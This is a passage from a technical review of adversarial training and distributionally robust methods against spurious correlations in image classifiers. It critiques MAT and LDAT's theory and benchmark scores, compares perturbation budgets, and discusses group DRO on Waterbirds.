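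They also describe a geometric skew, which remains even after unlimited training. In the digit and CIFAR-10 data they examined, a classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. Few images have the unusual background, so core features can separate them with small weights. The max-margin classifier then keeps its weights small by using the background to classify the many ordinary images. The ratio $\kappa$ is the weight norm needed to fit the unusual images by core features alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the images. With $\beta = 1$, the spurious weight lies roughly between $1-2\sqrt{\kappa}$ and $1/\kappa-1$. If $\kappa$ is 0.01, the spurious weight is at least 0.8. Reversing the background then lowers the margin by at least 1.6, so the classifier misclassifies an image that had a margin of 1.

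In *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and Neyshabur (2021) interpret existing robustness methods as remedies for these two skews. But the skews may not account for all the accuracy lost in new domains. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva removed every source of spurious correlation they could think of from a dataset, and classifiers still did worse out of distribution.

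### The theorem for MAT and LDAT

Wang and colleagues keep the cow-camel example and the assumption of no geometric skew, and add a shared perturbation $\delta$ to both features. With $u=\delta y/(2\beta)$, their theorem gives the lower bound

$$\Omega\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\frac{1}{\beta+\delta y}\,\ln\frac{c_1+p}{c_2+p^{1/2-u}(1-p)^{1/2+u}}}{M\ln(t+1)}\right]\right)\;\le\;\frac{w_s\beta}{|w_cx_c|}$$

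$$c_1=\frac{2(2M(1+\delta)-1)}{(\beta+\delta y)^2},\qquad c_2=\frac{2(2M(1+\delta)-1)}{(\beta+\delta y)^{3/2-u}(\beta-\delta y)^{1/2+u}}$$

Setting $\delta=0$ recovers the ERM lower bound, apart from how the factor $1/\beta$ is written. They then show that the new bound does not rise steadily with $p$ if

$$2uc_1+c_2+\tfrac34+\tfrac32u<0$$

and conclude that shared perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features when the correlation is strong.

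This conclusion does not follow, because a smaller lower bound does not imply a smaller ratio. If reliance must be at least 0.1, it could still be 0.9. The ERM lower bound already illustrates how loose such bounds can be. In the four-point example with $\beta$ = 1 and $p$ = 0.9, it guarantees a spurious weight of 0.23, while the actual weight approaches 1.10. Only a lower upper bound could show that perturbations help. The proof does contain an upper bound on the spurious weight,

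$$w_s<\frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\beta+\delta y}{\beta-\delta y}\right)$$

but it rises with $p$ just as it does for ERM, and averaging it over equally common cows and camels gives exactly the ERM value.

### Checking the condition

The condition also fails for small perturbations, where it would be needed most. As $\delta$ approaches zero, $u$ vanishes and both $c_1$ and $c_2$ approach $2(2M-1)/\beta^2$. This limit is positive because $M$ is at least 1, so the left side of the condition stays above ¾. The theorem therefore gives no benefit in this case, even though it describes $u$ as close to zero. *Improving Out-of-distribution Robustness by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors* (Wang, Wang and colleagues), an earlier draft of the paper, gives a different bound and condition, but that condition cannot hold near $\delta=0$ either.

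A single perturbation also cannot satisfy the published condition for both labels. The proof assumes that $|\delta| < \beta$ and $c_1 > 0$, which makes $c_2$ positive as well. The value of $u$ is positive for cows when $\delta$ is positive and for camels when $\delta$ is negative. For the label with positive $u$, every term on the left side of the condition is positive, so the condition fails.

For the other label, the condition can hold only if $|\delta|$ is more than about 0.8 times $\beta$, so the perturbation must be nearly as large as the spurious feature. With $\beta$ = 1, $M$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 0.9, the left side is about −20.6 for camels and 28.3 for cows.

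Even for the camels, the bound hardly falls. The fraction inside the logarithm starts at 1.15845 when $p$ = 0.5, drops by about four millionths near $p$ = 0.6, and is above its starting value by $p$ = 0.7. It then rises to 1.1607 as $p$ approaches 1. For any positive $c_1$ and $c_2$, the fraction is larger near $p$ = 1 than at $p$ = 0.5. A bound that "does not increase monotonically" can therefore still be highest when the correlation is strongest.

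The four-point example is simple enough to check the conclusion directly. Suppose that $\beta$ = 1, cows and camels are equally common, and the adversary always finds the worst shared perturbation within an L2 budget $\varepsilon$ below 1. The perturbation moves every score by $\pm\varepsilon\|w\|$, which helps one class and hurts the other, so the average loss becomes

$$\cosh(\varepsilon\|w\|)\,\big[p\,e^{-(w_c+w_s)}+(1-p)\,e^{-(w_c-w_s)}\big]$$

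The spurious weight then approaches $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as in ERM. The core weight eventually grows like $\ln t/(1-\varepsilon)$ instead of $\ln t$, which multiplies the ratio by about $1-\varepsilon$. With a budget of 0.1, reliance would be about 10% lower than with ERM after very long training, and it would still rise with $p$. Per-example perturbations replace the hyperbolic cosine with $e^{\varepsilon\|w\|}$ and have the same long-run effect. The model therefore provides no reason to share perturbations across a domain or to lower their rank, which does not appear in the theorem.

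### Benchmark scores

The case for MAT and LDAT thus rests on experiments. Wang and colleagues compared them with ERM and per-example training on five datasets, using their own runs for all four methods. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors over three runs:

| Dataset | ERM | Per-example | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 81.7 ± 0.3 | 81.5 ± 0.3 | 82.3 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 0.5 |
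| OfficeHome | 62.1 ± 0.1 | 62.1 ± 0.3 | 64.5 ± 2.1 | 61.0 ± 0.9 |
| VLCS | 74.4 ± 1.0 | 76.2 ± 0.3 | 74.6 ± 0.8 | 75.3 ± 0.3 |
| NICO | 73.2 ± 1.9 | 69.7 ± 1.6 | 74.2 ± 1.5 | 74.4 ± 1.6 |
| Colored MNIST | 28.1 ± 1.5 | 29.1 ± 1.5 | 65.4 ± 8.1 | 52.5 ± 5.4 |
| Average of all five | 63.9 | 63.7 | 72.2 | 69.1 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 72.9 | 72.4 | 73.9 | 73.3 |

MAT leads ERM by 8.3 points on average, but about 90% of that comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, MAT's lead is 1.1 points, with a combined standard error of about 0.9, and LDAT's lead shrinks from about 5 points to 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.7. MAT has a higher mean than ERM on every dataset, but its gain on OfficeHome is barely larger than the standard error, and its gains on VLCS and NICO are well within it. On VLCS, plain per-example training did better than either new method.

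Wang and colleagues report slightly different figures in the preprint. There, per-example training scores 82.6% on PACS, 0.9 points above ERM instead of 0.2 points below it. They give its five-dataset average as 64.3%, but the five scores in the preprint average 63.9%. They also describe averages of 73.7% for MAT, 72.7% for LDAT and 71.5% for per-example training as covering the four datasets other than Colored MNIST, but these averages exclude VLCS too.

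The hyperparameter search used fewer random draws than DomainBed's 20, and the network for the photographic datasets was a ResNet-18 instead of DomainBed's ResNet-50. On PACS, OfficeHome and VLCS, the search also differed by method. For ERM and per-example training, it varied weight decay and dropout, two common regularisers. For MAT and LDAT, it kept these fixed and varied $k$ or $l$ and the perturbation's learning rate.

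Wang and colleagues set the search ranges partly by test accuracy. On PACS, they tried three learning rates for MAT's weights and kept the two with the higher test accuracy. The final MAT score on PACS, 82.3%, equals the best score in a separate sweep over $k$, and both methods' scores on VLCS equal the best in the corresponding sweeps. Model selection on the training domains, which they report using for these datasets, could have picked the same settings. But if the reported scores were chosen as the best in the sweeps, they are somewhat too high, and a difference of half a point on PACS could disappear.

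### Colored MNIST

MAT and LDAT make their large gains on Colored MNIST only in the reversed domain, with models selected on that same domain. Wang and colleagues chose this selection rule because "it can enlarge the gaps in OOD performance among the algorithms", and say that the gaps are marginal when models are selected on the training domains. MAT and LDAT therefore have the same limitation as DAT and IRM, which also needed labelled test data to beat ERM in the reversed domain.

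MAT's 65.4% is well above the 50% of a constant guess, so at least some of the runs probably learned to recognise digits. But its standard error over three runs is 8.1 points, so single runs typically differed from the average by about 14 points. IRM's 60.2%, which the paper takes from Ye and colleagues, is within one standard error of MAT's score. LDAT's 52.5% is too close to 50% to show that it learned the digits.

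Xin and colleagues measured 47.5 ± 2.6 for DAT on the same domain, also with selection on the test domain. The gap between MAT and DAT is about twice the combined error. Since both methods have the same objective, a real gap would have to come from the optimisation, such as MAT's slower start, or from the hyperparameter search. MAT's search included perturbation step sizes from 0.01 to 10. Per-example training used a fixed step of 0.1, so its poor score on this dataset is not a fair comparison. Running DAT with MAT's step sizes would show whether the mixture helps.

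### Varying k and l

Wang and colleagues also varied $k$ and $l$ with the other hyperparameters held fixed. In this setting ERM scored 79.7% on PACS, 74.2% on VLCS and 69.7% on NICO:

| $k$ or $l$ | PACS, MAT | PACS, LDAT | VLCS, MAT | VLCS, LDAT | NICO, MAT | NICO, LDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.6 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 66.2 |
| 10 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 70.5 | 67.7 |
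| 15 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 71.1 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 82.3 | 79.9 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 69.5 | 67.8 |
| 25 | 80.8 | 80.0 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| 30 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.4 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 67.2 |

They conclude that very small values are too simple and that moderate ones work best across datasets, such as $k$ = 10 and $l$ = 15, which beat ERM on all three. The scores hardly support this pattern. As $l$ goes from 5 to 15, LDAT's accuracy on PACS rises from 79.4% to 82.2% and then falls to 80.1%, changes much larger than the reported errors of about half a point. On NICO, LDAT scores below ERM at five of the six ranks. Another ERM run with the same fixed settings scored 70.7% on NICO, which neither $k$ = 10 nor $l$ = 15 beats.

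MAT beats ERM on PACS at every $k$, by 1.5 points on average. But per-example training with the same fixed settings scored 81.5%, slightly above MAT's average of 81.2%. So the gain on this dataset, where diversity shift dominates, does not seem to depend on sharing the perturbation.

On Colored MNIST, much larger values of $k$ and $l$ lowered accuracy sharply:

| $k$ or $l$ | MAT | LDAT |
|---|---|---|
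| Up to 20 | 65.4 ± 8.1 | 52.5 ± 5.4 |
| 200 | 34.9 ± 20.2 | 24.9 ± 8.9 |
| 500 | 25.6 ± 8.5 | 19.0 ± 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 23.4 ± 10.8 | 10.3 ± 0.1 |

Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for low rank, but rank cannot explain either column. MNIST digits are 28 pixels wide, so no perturbation of one channel can have a rank above 28. Setting $l$ to 200, 500 or 1,000 therefore puts no limit on rank, yet LDAT's accuracy keeps falling. Even at $l$ = 20, the two thin matrices contain 1,120 numbers per channel, more than the channel's 784 pixels.

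Changing $l$ does affect the optimisation. A step on $A$ and $B$ moves their product by an amount that depends on the size of both matrices. With random starting values this amount grows with $l$, so the same learning rate produces larger and perhaps less stable steps. Raising $k$ in MAT has the opposite effect. With 1,000 equal weights, the mixture starts at about 3% of the budget and moves a thousand times more slowly than in DAT. The mixture is then so weak that training is close to ERM, which fits MAT's score of 23.4 ± 10.8 against 28.1% for ERM.

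A direct test of the effect of low rank would compare DAT with LDAT at several ranks below 28, adjusting the step size so that the perturbation grows equally fast in every run. On photographs, the same comparison could use ranks from 1 to 224.

### Heatmaps and single-domain training

As further evidence, Wang and colleagues show heatmaps of the regions that most influence the prediction in a few NICO pictures. The maps for MAT and LDAT concentrate on the animal, while those for ERM and per-example training also cover the background. In one picture with a complicated background, MAT's map fits the animal better than LDAT's. They used the most accurate model for each method and report no average over the dataset. Pictures with outlined objects, such as those in RIVAL10, would make it possible to measure how much of each heatmap falls inside the object.

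They also report that, with a single training domain on PACS, MAT averages 81.0% and LDAT 81.2%, compared with 63.8% for an earlier method, NCDG. These scores are hard to believe as single-domain results. Xin and colleagues got 59.9% for DAT and 59.8% for ERM in that setting, and MAT's own score with three training domains is only 82.3%. The accuracy on each test style also hardly depends on the training style. On photographs, for instance, MAT scores 94.1% after training on art, 94.2% after cartoons and 93.3% after sketches, although black-and-white sketches contain no colour and little texture. Networks trained on several domains would produce scores like these, so the experiment may not have used the intended training data. An ERM baseline would have revealed such a problem, but the comparison doesn't include one.

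## What happens when the perturbation budget is large

Wang and colleagues got the idea for MAT and LDAT from an experiment on perturbation size. They reasoned that a new domain differs from the training data far more than an ordinary adversarial image does, so a method for new domains should tolerate large perturbations during training. In their experiment, per-example training performed poorly when perturbations were large, while training with a shared perturbation performed well. But Xin and colleagues found on the same dataset that large perturbations can harm DAT too.

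### Budgets in grey levels

Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ changes each value by $\varepsilon/388$. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 grey levels, which makes the budgets easier to picture:

| L2 budget | Change per value, 0–1 scale | Grey levels | Grey levels if images are standardised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00026 | 0.07 | 0.015 |
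| 1 | 0.0026 | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 66 | 15 |

The last column accounts for the standardisation step in DomainBed's usual preprocessing, which subtracts the ImageNet mean from each colour channel and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.23. One unit after this step equals about 0.23 on the original scale. Xin and colleagues perturb images after DomainBed's augmentation step, which includes standardisation, so their budgets are probably in standardised units. Neither they nor Wang and colleagues state the scale.

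On either scale, a budget of 0.1 spread over the whole image changes each value by far less than one grey level. Even concentrated in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels, it would change each value there by only about 1.5 grey levels. By contrast, a budget of 100 on the 0–1 scale is about the size of the grass-to-sand background swap estimated earlier.

The same budget allows much larger changes on Colored MNIST. Images in DomainBed's version have 28 × 28 pixels and two colour channels, or 1,568 values, so a budget of 10 is enough to change every value by 64 grey levels. Moving the strokes of a typical digit from one channel to the other takes an L2 distance of roughly 13. Two images can be at most 39.6 apart, so a larger budget imposes no limit.

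### The experiment on NICO

Wang and colleagues trained networks on NICO at several perturbation scales, with the other settings fixed, and measured average test accuracy over three runs. At large scales, adversarial training with a separate perturbation for each example lost a lot of accuracy. The method they call UAT did better, but it used one perturbation per domain, so it is really DAT.

Wang and colleagues label the plot's norm as L2 in the preprint and as L∞ in the conference version, although in the main text of both they describe the scale as the L2 norm of the perturbation. They write in the preprint that UAT keeps its accuracy at large scales, but in the conference version only that it does better there than per-example training. A UAT curve that fell, but less steeply than the one for per-example training, would support only the second claim. Both versions give the accuracies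 only as curves.

The norm matters because the step size stayed at 0.1 while the budget varied. A single FGSM step moves every value by 0.1, an L2 distance of about 39, so one step uses up any smaller L2 budget. Under L∞, the same step has a size of only 0.1, so raising the budget above 0.1 would not change per-example training unless it took several steps or started from a random point. The shared perturbation can still grow past 0.1 because it carries over from batch to batch.

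Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of sharing perturbations to the low rank of backgrounds and the similarity of spurious features within a domain. A simpler explanation is that a shared perturbation destroys less information. Suppose one feature is 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and the budget is 1. Per-example perturbations can move both classes to 0, which makes the feature useless. A shared perturbation that moves cows to 0 also moves camels to −2, so the gap between them is still 2, and a network can learn to discount the fixed pattern.

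The same reasoning applies to the background. If grass and sand differ by 2 before the shared perturbation, they still differ by 2 afterwards, and the network can still use the difference. Tolerating a large shared perturbation is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on spurious features. It shows that training still works under the perturbation, but the method is meant to outperform ERM.

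### DAT with different L2 budgets

Xin and colleagues varied DAT's budget and step size on NICO. For each entry in the table below, they drew both at random from the ranges shown. The entries give test accuracy in per cent:

| L2 budget | Steps of 0.0001–0.001 | Steps of 0.001–0.01 | Steps of 0.01–0.1 | Steps of 0.1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01–0.1 | 72.6 ± 1.7 | 72.0 ± 2.1 | 68.9 ± 1.5 | – |
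| 0.1–1 | – | 71.2 ± 0.4 | 66.6 ± 1.7 | 69.4 ± 0.4 |
| 1–10 | – | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 67.9 ± 2.0 | 67.4 ± 0.4 |

ERM scored 72.1% on this dataset. DAT matched it only with tiny budgets and trailed it by 4 to 7.5 points at budgets of 1 to 10. Xin and colleagues conclude that budgets above 0.1 begin to damage the core features.

They also conclude that the step size matters less than the budget, but the two effects are similar in size in their scores. Averaged over step sizes, accuracy falls by 4.5 points from the smallest budgets to the largest. Within a single row, varying the step size changes accuracy by 3.3 to 4.6 points.

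The two papers could both be right if their results differ because of step size. In the column for steps of 0.001 to 0.01, accuracy falls from 72.0% to 64.6% as the budget grows. In the column for steps of 0.01 to 0.1, it is already 68.9% at the smallest budgets and falls only to 67.9%. Wang and colleagues used a step of 0.1, at the edge of this range, so their shared perturbation could have produced a nearly flat curve. DAT's accuracy would then appear stable at large budgets partly because the large step had already lowered it at small ones. This explanation is tentative because the two papers may scale their steps differently.

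The best entry, 72.6%, is also DAT's score in the main benchmark comparison, where the search on NICO covered exactly those ranges. If Xin and colleagues chose the ranges after seeing these test scores, picking the best of nine entries could explain DAT's half-point lead over ERM.

### The opposite trend under L∞

With an L∞ limit, DAT did best at the largest budgets. Converting each L∞ budget to the largest L2 distance it permits puts the two sweeps on one scale:

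| L∞ budget | Largest L2 distance permitted | Step size | Accuracy on NICO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001–0.01 | 0.4–4 | 0.0001–0.001 | 68.5 ± 0.2 |
| 0.01–0.1 | 4–39 | 0.001–0.01 | 67.9 ± 2.4 |
| 0.1–1 | 39–388 | 0.001–0.01 | 72.5 ± 1.6 |

The sweeps are consistent where they overlap. The first two rows permit L2 distances from 0.4 to 39, and their scores resemble those for L2 budgets of 1 to 10. Only the last row's scores differ noticeably, and its permitted distances are larger than any in the L2 sweep.

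Chance may explain much of the differences between these rows. The last row leads the middle one by 4.6 points, about 1.6 times their combined error. Its lead over the first row is about 2.5 times the combined error, which is harder to attribute to chance, but error bars from a few runs are rough. ERM alone scores from 69.7% to 73.2% on NICO in the two papers, depending on the run and the settings.

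Step size cannot explain the difference between the last two rows, because they share the same range. Whether the perturbation ever reached its limit matters more, and that depends on how DAT takes its steps. Xin and colleagues describe the update only as one step of gradient ascent. If the step follows the raw gradient and the average gradient length is 0.1, even the largest step size in these rows moves the perturbation by only 0.001 each time. Over the 8,000 training iterations on NICO, it could travel an L2 distance of at most 8, or about 0.02 per value. Most values would stay below 0.1, so the higher limit in the last row would hardly matter.

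If the step follows the sign of the gradient instead, each step changes every value by the full step size. Even if the direction changed at random, a typical value would drift by about 0.09 with the smallest steps and 0.9 with the largest, so the limit would matter a great deal. The networks in the last row would then have matched ERM despite training on heavily altered pictures. That fits the point that a shared pattern leaves the differences between pictures intact.

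There are bounds on how far the perturbation can grow. If the pattern reached a limit of 1 everywhere on the 0–1 scale, DAT's clipping step would turn every picture in the domain into the same black-and-white image, and the network could learn nothing from them. On standardised images, the same limit equals about 58 grey levels, which is a large change but leaves much of the picture intact. The cap on each image's loss, which Xin and colleagues set at 2, also slows the perturbation's growth, because an image stops contributing to it once the network gives the image's true class a probability below about 14%.

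Model selection adds more uncertainty because each row covers a tenfold range of budgets, and the selected model in the last row could have had a budget close to 0.1. Recording the selected budgets and the final size of each perturbation would resolve most of this uncertainty. Repeating the L2 sweep at budgets of 10 to 100 would show whether accuracy really recovers there.

### The budgets behind the benchmark scores

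The main comparisons used very different L2 budgets:

| Method | Colored MNIST | NICO | PACS | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.1–100 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.1–100 | 0.3–5 |
| UAT | 0.1–100 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.1–100 | 1–3.2 |
| Per-example (Xin and colleagues) | 0.1–10 | 0.1–1 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.1–1 |
| MAT and LDAT | 0.1–100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

In these comparisons, per-example training never had a budget above 1 on photographs, whereas DAT could use up to 100 on PACS. Xin and colleagues do not report which budgets the selected PACS models used, so DAT's score there could come from a small or a large budget.

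The table undermines the original motivation for MAT and LDAT. Both methods also used a budget of 0.1 on OfficeHome and VLCS, so their perturbations averaged at most 0.07 grey levels per value on all four photographic datasets. A background swap is about a thousand times larger. Even the universal perturbations that fool most ImageNet networks can be 150 times larger under their L∞ limit of 10/255. The training therefore contained no large shifts, so they cannot explain any gains on these datasets. A mild regularising effect, the hyperparameter search and chance are all more plausible explanations.

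Colored MNIST is the only dataset where the explanation could apply. The search for MAT and LDAT there included budgets large enough to change an image completely, and both methods made large gains. About 13% of the budgets drawn would exceed the distance between any two images. But the gains could also come from the wide search, which gives test-domain selection a more varied set of runs to choose from. A breakdown of accuracy by budget would show whether the successful runs were the ones with large perturbations, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

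### Perturbations that change what people see

Large budgets cause a separate problem in per-example training, even without a new domain, because the perturbation can change what an image appears to show while its label stays the same. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) studied this on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, people hardly notice the perturbation. At 32/255, it often changes what they would call the object. At 16/255, some perturbed images look unchanged, while others start to resemble another class. One frog came to look partly like a deer, but training still required the answer "frog".

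Training on these contradictory examples lowers accuracy on clean images. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255, the clean accuracy of standard PGD training fell from 81.1% to 64.9%, though its accuracy under a strong attack of 16/255 rose from 15.8% to 26.7%. With TRADES, a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images, both measures fell, clean accuracy from 80.5% to 75.3% and accuracy under the same attack from 19.3% to 10.1%.

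Their remedy, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), raises the budget gradually. Up to three quarters of the maximum, it trains in much the usual way. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of perturbation:

1. One raises the loss but pays a penalty for changing how the picture looks, as judged by a network-based measure of visual similarity. The model must keep its original prediction.
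2. The other has no such penalty and may change the apparent class. The target is then a blend of the model's predictions for the clean picture and for a strongly perturbed one.

With a maximum budget of 16/255, OA-AT kept 80.2% clean accuracy. Attacks that do not use gradients tend to leave the apparent class unchanged. Against such attacks at 16/255, OA-AT scored 29.6%, compared with 27.2% for the best earlier method. Much of the usual loss of clean accuracy at this budget is therefore avoidable.

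The frog that turns into a deer is a small-scale version of the cow and camel problem. A budget large enough to change the background also lets the attack change the animal. OA-AT's blended targets reduce the damage from such images, but they rely on the model's own predictions, which would be misleading if the model had learned to use backgrounds.

Addepalli and colleagues also found that low-contrast images change their apparent class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. A single budget for every domain could therefore be safe for bold sketches but too large for dim night photographs from a wildlife camera.

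### Small budgets and image corruptions

Large shifts may not call for large perturbations. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found that tiny budgets give the best protection against corruptions that lie far outside them. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over all five severity levels, ordinary training reached 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but the usual budget of 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training. The paper uses images on the 0–1 scale, so these budgets are one and eight grey levels.

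They attribute the decline to the loss of accuracy on clean images at larger budgets, which carries over to corrupted images. On 100 ImageNet classes, where they also searched for the best budget, the gains were much smaller. Accuracy on corrupted images rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L∞ perturbations and to 48.4% with L2.

The choice of budget may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that L∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruptions, especially fog and low contrast. Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier work often used published robust models without adjusting the budget. In the 2020 study, UAT slightly raised average accuracy on ImageNet-C but caused severe drops on some corruptions. This agrees with the results on NICO, where a shared perturbation did less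 harm than separate ones.

Another experiment by Kireev and colleagues suggests why DAT might suffer at large budgets. They trained a network on pictures that all had random noise of one fixed strength, and it did best at about that strength and worse on cleaner pictures. When they added noise to only half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Per-example adversarial training did not have this problem, and mixing in clean pictures made little difference to it. DAT networks train only on pictures that carry the domain's pattern and then classify pictures without it, so they could adapt to a large pattern in the same way. DAT has not been tested with half of each batch left unperturbed, which would be easy to do.

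*Generalist++* (2025) offers more recent evidence in favour of weaker perturbations. It compares adversarial training methods on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Friendly adversarial training, which stops an attack early once it has fooled the model often enough, beat standard adversarial training in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. The paper calls these tests out-of-distribution and mentions changes of style and background, but the test sets contain only artificially altered CIFAR pictures and do not reverse any correlation.

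### Larger budgets and actual domain shift

Addepalli and colleagues tested attacks and corruptions, and Kireev and colleagues tested corruptions, so neither study shows what large budgets do in a new domain. The recent *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* involves a real change of domain, but audio perturbations have no direct equivalent in grey levels. Wang, Pan and Wang studied a change in the spurious correlation, but they used synthetic features and mapped the effects of that change at a budget of only 0.01.

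The evidence from natural images mostly concerns per-example training, and it is unfavourable to large budgets. Zou and Liu's comparatively large budget lowered accuracy on PACS. Among the ImageNet models that Moayeri and colleagues tested, those trained with larger L2 budgets tended to rely more on backgrounds.

The adversarially fine-tuned CLIP models give a closer comparison because the training method stays the same while the budget doubles. When the budget rose from 2/255 to 4/255, TeCoA lost 5.2 points on ImageNet, 8.0 on ObjectNet and 4.2 on sketches, while FARE lost 3.7, 9.5 and 3.0 points respectively. Both lost the most on ObjectNet, though not necessarily because of its backgrounds.

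## Perturbations restricted to styles, attributes, groups or internal features

An adversary with a pixel budget large enough to replace an image's background can also replace the animal in front of it. Several methods avoid this problem by letting the adversary change only what might differ in a new domain, such as the style of an image, the position of an object, or how often each background occurs. Most need some advance knowledge of the shift, though far less than labelled examples from the new domain would provide.

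### Three worst-case sets for Waterbirds

In Waterbirds, about 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, but in the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. To get the test distribution from the training distribution, one would therefore have to switch the background of about 45% of the birds.

As in the cow example, assume that the animal fills a quarter of the picture and that each changed value shifts by 0.3. Replacing the background then moves a picture an L2 distance of about 101, and replacing the bird moves it 58. Replacing 45% of the backgrounds gives a root-mean-square distance of 101 × √0.45 ≈ 68, far beyond the usual budgets. A ball of radius 68 would contain the test distribution, but it would also contain a distribution in which every bird is swapped for the other kind and keeps its old label, which is now wrong.

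Restricting the perturbation to the background with a mask solves this problem. The mask $m$ is 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and the perturbed picture is $x+(1-m)\delta$. With a limit of 0.3 or more per value, the adversary can turn a lake into a forest but cannot change the bird. The resulting set contains the test distribution, along with birds on snow and many backgrounds that would never appear in a photograph. This method requires an outline of every training bird, which is available for Waterbirds because its makers pasted in cut-out birds.

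Reweighting changes how much each training picture counts and leaves its pixels unchanged. The training set has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and the test distribution mixes the same groups in different proportions. Giving each picture of a bird on the wrong background a weight of 10, and every other picture a weight of 0.53, reproduces the test proportions. This requires a background label for every training picture.

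| Permitted change | Must be known | Contains test distribution | Contains all birds on snow | Can replace the bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, usual budget | – | No | No | No |
| Pixels, root-mean-square distance up to 68 | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Background pixels only | Outline of each bird | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group proportions | Background label | Yes | No | No |

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives a similar reason for not relying on small balls. When only the proportions of groups change, the new distribution can be far from the old one in any standard distance.

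### Group DRO

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds to study reweighting. The method they tested, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the loss of whichever group the model does worst on:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\mathcal{L}] \;=\; \min_\theta\;\max_{\beta}\;\sum_g \beta_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}[\mathcal{L}]$$

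Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, and the proportions $\beta_g$ are non-negative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because a weighted average of the group losses is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The adversary therefore changes the group proportions rather than the pixels. During training, group DRO keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by an amount that grows exponentially with that group's loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the network on the weighted loss.

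A classifier that uses only the background has an average training error of 5% on Waterbirds, but its error is 100% in two of the four groups. A classifier that uses the bird's shape therefore scores better under the group DRO objective, even if its error is 15% in every group.

Large networks complicate this, because they can fit almost every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in all the groups, and group DRO has little left to trade off. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried a much stronger penalty on the weights and, separately, stopping the training early. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group, in per cent:

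| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularisation makes ERM less accurate on the rarest groups in the two image datasets, because a network that cannot fit every example first fails to fit the few unusual ones. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 of the 4,795 images. Group DRO prevents this loss of accuracy on rare groups, but with early stopping it lowers average accuracy by one to three points.

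In the text dataset MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction in the training data, so the rarest group consists of sentences that contain such a word but follow from the other sentence. With early stopping, group DRO raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 11.7 points and lowered its average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4%. A stronger weight penalty did not help. Yi and colleagues instead perturbed BERT's word vectors and gained one or two points, but their tests did not isolate a spurious correlation.

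### Shifts within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same at test time as in training. With 56 waterbirds on land to learn from, this is a risky assumption. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, therefore let each group's distribution move as well:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_\beta\;\sum_g\beta_g\,\mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z(x)\|\le\varepsilon_g}\mathcal{L}(h(z'),y)\Big],\qquad \varepsilon_g=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

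Here $z(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer, $h$ is the final layer, and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. Each training step

1. draws a group at random and an example from it,
2. moves the example's features one gradient step towards higher loss and projects them back into the ball,
3. raises the group's weight according to the new loss, and
4. updates the network.

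ADA also measured distance between features, which helps least with the spurious features that the network relies on most. Here the group weights handle the known spurious attribute, so the feature ball only needs to cover other changes.

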